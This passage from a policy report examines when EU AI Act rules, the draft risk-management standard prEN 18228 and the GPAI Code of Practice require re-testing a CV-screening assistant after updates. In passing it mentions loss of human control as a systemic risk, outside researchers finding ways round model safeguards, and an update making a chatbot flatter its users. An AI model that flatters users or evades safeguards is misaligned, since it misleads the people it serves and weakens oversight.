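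Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safeguards and make new requirements apply. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. For systems developed without training a model, it covers only the test data. A vendor that had only written prompts for someone else's model could reasonably have assessed its test data alone. Once it trains the model on recruiters' past decisions, it has to examine those decisions for bias, which its first assessment did not cover.

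Later rounds are less certain. In another of CERRE's variants, the employer regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The vendor could plan for such rounds if it specified the source of the data, the checks on it and the largest acceptable shift for each group.

Using the assistant for promotions changes its purpose. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion decisions separately, and CERRE considers moving from one listed use to another a substantial change. The vendor needs a new assessment before it advertises the assistant for promotions, however well the product performs. It is less clear whether using the assistant for a wider range of jobs changes its purpose. If the instructions limit it to entry-level retail jobs, using it to select store managers arguably does, because the definition of intended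 purpose includes the specific context of use.

An employer might start using the assistant for promotions without telling the vendor. In CERRE's main scenario, a retailer also adds appraisal and attendance records and a feature that analyses videos, and the combined change is likely to be a substantial modification. If the employer only uploads its own staff's CVs, it is less clear whether this is a substantial modification. The employer has changed how it uses the system but arguably not the system itself, and the rule on new purposes in Article 25(1) covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The employer would still be ignoring the instructions for use, which the Act requires deployers to follow.

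### Gate results as evidence

Release-gate results are most useful for the scoring instruction, the model upgrade and the fine-tuning, because whether these changes require a new assessment depends partly on how the system behaves. If the vendor set limits before the test and can show that the new version stayed within them, it has evidence that compliance was not affected. A failed test is stronger evidence that compliance was affected, and a vendor that released the update anyway would find it hard to argue that nothing relevant had changed.

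Passing a non-inferiority test does not establish that an update needs no new conformity assessment, because the test's margin is not a legal threshold. In the earlier worked example, the update could pass with a one-point margin even though violations had risen significantly. Under the *Blue Guide*, releasing that update would probably count as raising the level of risk. The vendor can respond that the initial assessment had already accepted an increase of up to one point, but only if that assessment included the margin. A margin chosen afterwards would carry much less weight.

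The tests also cover only some of the requirements. A better model may justify its decisions so persuasively that recruiters stop checking them, which would weaken human oversight without affecting the name-pair results. Test scores also cannot show that the system's intended purpose is unchanged.

Before starting a staged release, the vendor should decide whether the update requires a new assessment. CERRE points out that giving an updated version to some users could count either as development or as deployment of the modified system. If it counts as deployment and the modification is substantial, the new assessment must come before the release. The Act allows some high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions before they are assessed, but the provider needs a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. For a hiring tool, those people would generally include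 the applicants.

When it is unclear whether a change requires a new assessment, doing one is often the safer choice for this vendor. The vendor needs no outside assessor, can reuse evidence that still applies, and has to run most of the tests anyway. If it decides against a new assessment, it should add its reasons to its record of the change, so that an authority can check whether it considered the right risks.

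## Two texts that say more about when to test again: the draft risk-management standard and the code for general-purpose models

Article 9 requires the vendor of the CV-screening assistant to keep managing risks after launch, but it doesn't list events that require a new test. There is more detail in prEN 18228, a draft European standard on AI risk management that went out for comment in May 2026, and in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The chapter supports compliance with Article 55, which binds the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it concerns the vendor's model supplier and not the vendor.

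### How a standard shifts the burden of proof

CEN and CENELEC are European standards organisations whose members are national bodies such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards for AI. The European Commission says it has asked them to cover ten areas, including risk management, quality management, accuracy and robustness. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the AI Act and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider does not comply.

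If an authority doubts that the vendor's risk management meets Article 9, a vendor that followed a cited standard can show that it did, and the authority then has to show what is still missing. Without a cited standard, the vendor has to explain why its own method is good enough.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements listed in an annex to each cited standard, which maps the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. Using a cited standard is voluntary. A provider may instead rely on another standard or its own method, but then it has to justify that choice.

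### The quality-management standard and changes to a system

The quality-management standard that CMS analysed as a draft has since completed all these steps. *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft, prEN 18286, failed its first vote because too few countries supported it, by number and by population. Reviewers submitted 1,288 comments. The standards bodies approved a later version in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

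The vendor can therefore already obtain a presumption that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The presumption doesn't cover Article 9, so an authority could accept that the vendor has a proper procedure for handling changes and still find that it tolerates too much bias.

The free extract of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists two clauses on changes. "Changes to AI systems" is about two pages long and comes between the clauses on suppliers and on post-market monitoring. "Planning of changes" is shorter and is grouped with audits and improvement, so it probably concerns changes to the quality system itself. The extract ends before the text of either clause, and the published version may differ after so many comments.

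Under the draft, the provider has to maintain whatever procedures it needs to meet the legal requirements throughout the product's life. It also sets quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals for meeting those requirements consistently. The CV vendor's 2% limit on name-pair failures could be one. "Quality" here means compliance with the law, whereas in ordinary quality management it includes what customers expect. An update that pleases employers but makes scores less fair would therefore lower quality in this sense.

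The draft also broadens the Act's definition of a substantial modification. The Act refers to compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, while the draft refers to compliance with all "applicable regulatory requirements", which include at least the whole AI Act. A standard can't amend the law, so whether the vendor needs a new conformity assessment still depends on the Act's definition. A vendor that used the draft's definition in its internal procedure would review a few more changes than it has to.

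### What the public can read of the risk-management draft

The free extract of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, contains the introduction, the scope, the table of contents and most of the definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 12, and the extract does not include their text. Readers have to buy the 71-page draft, for which DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a price of at least €173.40. The titles still show how the process fits together:

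| Clause | Subject | What the CV vendor would look for there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Management duties, acceptability criteria, risk management plan and file | Who sets the 2% limit, and when to revise it |
| 5 | The process across the system's life cycle | Whether an update starts a new round |
| 6 and 7 | Risk analysis and evaluation | How to rate the harm of an unfair score |
| 8 | Testing, including the test plan and real-world tests | Which tests to run, and when |
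| 9 | Risk control and the risk that remains | Whether to change the design or warn employers |
| 10 and 11 | Overall residual risk and management review | Whether the system as a whole is acceptable |
| 12 | Collecting and reviewing information before and after launch, and acting on it | Whether a complaint or a new attack calls for a test |

The public text doesn't settle whether the draft requires a test after every change or only an assessment of the change. A few definitions suggest that it requires only an assessment. "Post-market" covers every stage after launch, and the draft gives modifications as an example, so an update clearly falls within the risk-management process. But the draft allows a provider to verify a safeguard by testing, inspection, calculation or document review. For a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt, reading the change might be enough.

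The definition of a test plan is more demanding. The plan describes the aims of testing and "the means and schedule for achieving them", and the provider has to keep it in the risk management file. An auditor could check whether a vendor kept to a schedule such as "name pairs and career-break cases before each release, and every Monday on the live model", whereas "we test when necessary" gives no schedule to check.

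The provider must also consider the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the newest research. Regression suites are so common in software engineering that the vendor would struggle to call them experimental. The sequential tests that work like bets are much newer, and the vendor could reasonably wait to adopt them.

### A product-safety method applied to rights

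The draft's approach comes from product safety, as its introduction states. It takes several definitions from international safety guides and the term "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Its main steps also follow the order in ISO 14971, but it adds a separate clause on testing.

In this tradition, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That works well for a machine that can crush a hand, because engineers can count accidents and doctors can describe injuries. The harm from an unfair CV score is harder to rate. The draft therefore expands the definition of harm to include interference with fundamental rights, and states that an interference can occur without any detriment and without the affected person knowing about it.

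Under the draft's definition, a lower score could be a harm even if the applicant still gets an interview. Suppose the assistant invites anyone who scores above 70, and gives the same CV 82 points with a man's name and 75 with a woman's. Both applicants would be invited. The vendor's existing test would catch the difference, because it fails any pair whose scores differ by more than five points. The drift measure D would miss it, because it counts only moves between "invite", "refer" and "decline".

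Job applicants may also count as a vulnerable group. The draft includes people whose circumstances make them depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. A vendor that tests only on CVs from employed people would miss many of the people most affected by a wrong score.

### Criteria without acceptable levels

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 makes the same choice for medical devices. The choice makes sense for the draft because it has to cover hiring software, credit scoring and safety components in machinery, and a failure rate that is tolerable for a CV score could be disastrous for an emergency brake.

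The drawback is that two competitors can follow the same process and accept very different amounts of harm. With 50,000 applicants a year, a 2% limit on name-pair failures allows about 1,000 unfair scores, and a 5% limit allows 2,500. If both vendors document their reasoning well, an authority may find it hard to show that the vendor with the 5% limit has broken the rules, especially once the presumption of conformity applies.

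The draft restricts this freedom somewhat. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", so a company can't rely only on what is convenient or profitable. One annex covers evidence for acceptability criteria, and part of another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The draft also describes consulting affected people as useful when a provider sets its criteria. For the CV assistant, that could mean asking trade unions and parents' groups about the 2% limit before launch. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had wanted this kind of involvement.

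Companion standards may fill part of the gap. According to ETUC, JTC 21 is also drafting prEN 18283, on measuring and treating bias, and prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. For a name-pair test, the bias standard could matter more than the general risk standard.

### Status and criticism

The Finnish consultation on prEN 18228 closed on 9 July 2026 and the German one on 11 November, according to SFS (2026) and DIN. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 30 March 2027. That may be optimistic, because the quality-management standard took almost six months from the end of its consultation to adoption, and three more to be cited in the Official Journal. At the same pace after the German deadline, prEN 18228 would be adopted around May 2027 and cited around August, four months before the high-risk rules apply to the CV assistant.

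CEN is trying to shorten this process through the reforms in *Improving the EN Development Process*, which begin in late 2026. Under these reforms, a standard that passes its consultation normally goes straight to publication, with a second vote only if the committee makes technical changes. This would speed up prEN 18228 only if its first vote went better than prEN 18286's.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, has also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission does not ensure that JTC 21 works in a transparent, inclusive and accountable way. It objected that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of JTC 21 and its working groups, and raised concerns about who sits on the committee. The Ombudsman called these issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

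The complaint is particularly relevant to risk management because who should have a say in setting an acceptable failure rate is a political question, even though engineers can settle how to calculate the rate. Public-interest groups can, however, take part in the committee's work. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to the quality-management standard from the beginning.

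People who might want to object to prEN 18228 also have to pay to read its requirements while they can still influence them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justifies access to harmonised standards. A job applicant could use that ruling to request the quality-management standard, now that the Official Journal has cited it, but the ruling doesn't clearly cover a draft like prEN 18228.

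### When the Code calls for another evaluation

The Code's rules on repeated testing are public and much more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter names four risks that companies must always assess, which don't include unfair hiring decisions: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

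A company that signs the Code writes a safety framework, which must set out "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, which can be automated tests, throughout the model's life. The Code suggests defining these points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, access for new users, computing power used per answer, or "affordances", such as tools that let the model act. The company chooses the intervals, so one might test every month and another each time it doubles the computing power used in training.

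A full assessment demands more of the company, which must identify the risks, analyse them with model evaluations and other evidence, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. It must do this before the model goes on the market, and explain the result in a model report. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For instance, a company might accept a model's hacking ability only while the model has no unsupervised internet access.

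The company has to update the report, and repeat the full assessment behind it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has come about;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
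- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations.

These grounds cover most of the reasons a test result can go out of date, including new users and new attacks. xAI, which signed this chapter, lists similar grounds in its June 2026 framework.

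The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the company makes a deliberate change that calls for an update, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change. For events outside its control, it has a reasonable time to do so. Suppose a company wants to let its model spend ten times longer on hard problems from 1 June. If that could materially improve the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the company must complete the new assessment by then. If an outside researcher publishes a new way round the safeguards on 20 July, the company can keep the model available while it investigates, unless the risk is no longer acceptable.

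A company must also send an updated report for each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

The word "materially" narrows these rules considerably. A supplier that reroutes requests between servers, as Anthropic did in August 2025, would probably have no reason to reassess the risk of biological weapons. An update that made a chatbot flatter its users would require a new report only if it raised a systemic risk such as harmful manipulation. Bad advice about a business plan would probably not qualify as such a risk. The Code might therefore require no new assessment for most of the incidents that began the public record of harmful updates.

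### Lighter treatment for similar models

A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full assessment. The company compares the two models separately for each risk, and three conditions must hold. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the company must know of no other difference, for example in design or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

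If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company is also exempt from the six-monthly update and from publishing a summary of the model report.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive work on a smaller version of a known model. The benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a lower score means less risk, and a new flagship will rarely qualify because it usually scores higher. But the comparison depends on the quality of the test. Suppose two models each solve 30% of 300 hacking problems. If the results are treated as independent samples, the 95% upper bound on the difference is about six points, so equal scores would not rule out that the new model is noticeably more dangerous. A company should decide beforehand how much more dangerous a model could be and still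 count as similar (a non-inferiority margin), which the Code does not require in those terms.

The last condition has a similar weakness, because a company that looks less closely will know of fewer differences. A developer should search for new attacks on a model before claiming that it is similarly safe, because replaying old attacks can mislead, as it did in Mitra's study of Gemma.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

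Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show in some other way that it evaluates its models and reduces their systemic risks. Signing makes this easier, but it protects the company less than following a cited standard does. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool and reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

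The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

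The Commission promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That year has ended, so a supplier that promises trigger points in its framework and then ignores them now risks consequences beyond criticism.

### Triggers, thresholds and readers compared

| | prEN 18228 | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
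| Who would use it | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a test | The provider's own schedule; any specific events would be in the clauses on sale | Trigger points the company chooses; material changes, incidents and new findings; for top models, usually six months |
| Who sets the threshold | The provider, using objective criteria | The company, using measurable risk levels that it has to justify |
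| Who sees the result | The provider keeps it on file, and authorities can ask for it | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity, if the Official Journal cites it | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption |

Both texts let the company that wants to release the product set the threshold. The Code limits that choice somewhat by requiring the company to define measurable risk levels, allow a safety margin, and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Even so, two companies could set different thresholds for dangerous hacking ability.

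The larger difference is who reads the results. A model supplier has to give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model, and any update within five business days of completing it. The release doesn't need the Office's approval, but the Office can compare reports from several companies and notice if one is much more lenient than the others. The CV vendor may keep its results in its own files for years before an authority asks for them. If its threshold is too generous, a rejected applicant or a journalist may discover this before an authority does.

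The vendor can borrow from the Code without being bound by it. It could write trigger points for a new test into its test plan: a new model name in the supplier's responses, a rise in complaints, a new kind of job, a published attack on CV-screening tools, or six months without a full test. It could also state in advance what would undermine its current results, such as the supplier retiring the model that the vendor tested with its 500 name pairs.

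The vendor still can't count on the supplier's reports to warn it. Under the Code, those reports go to the AI Office, and any public summary would cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. A supplier could fulfil all its commitments, decide correctly that an update leaves those risks unchanged, and release a model that marks people down for career breaks. The vendor would find out through an update notice, if its contract requires one, or from its own next test.
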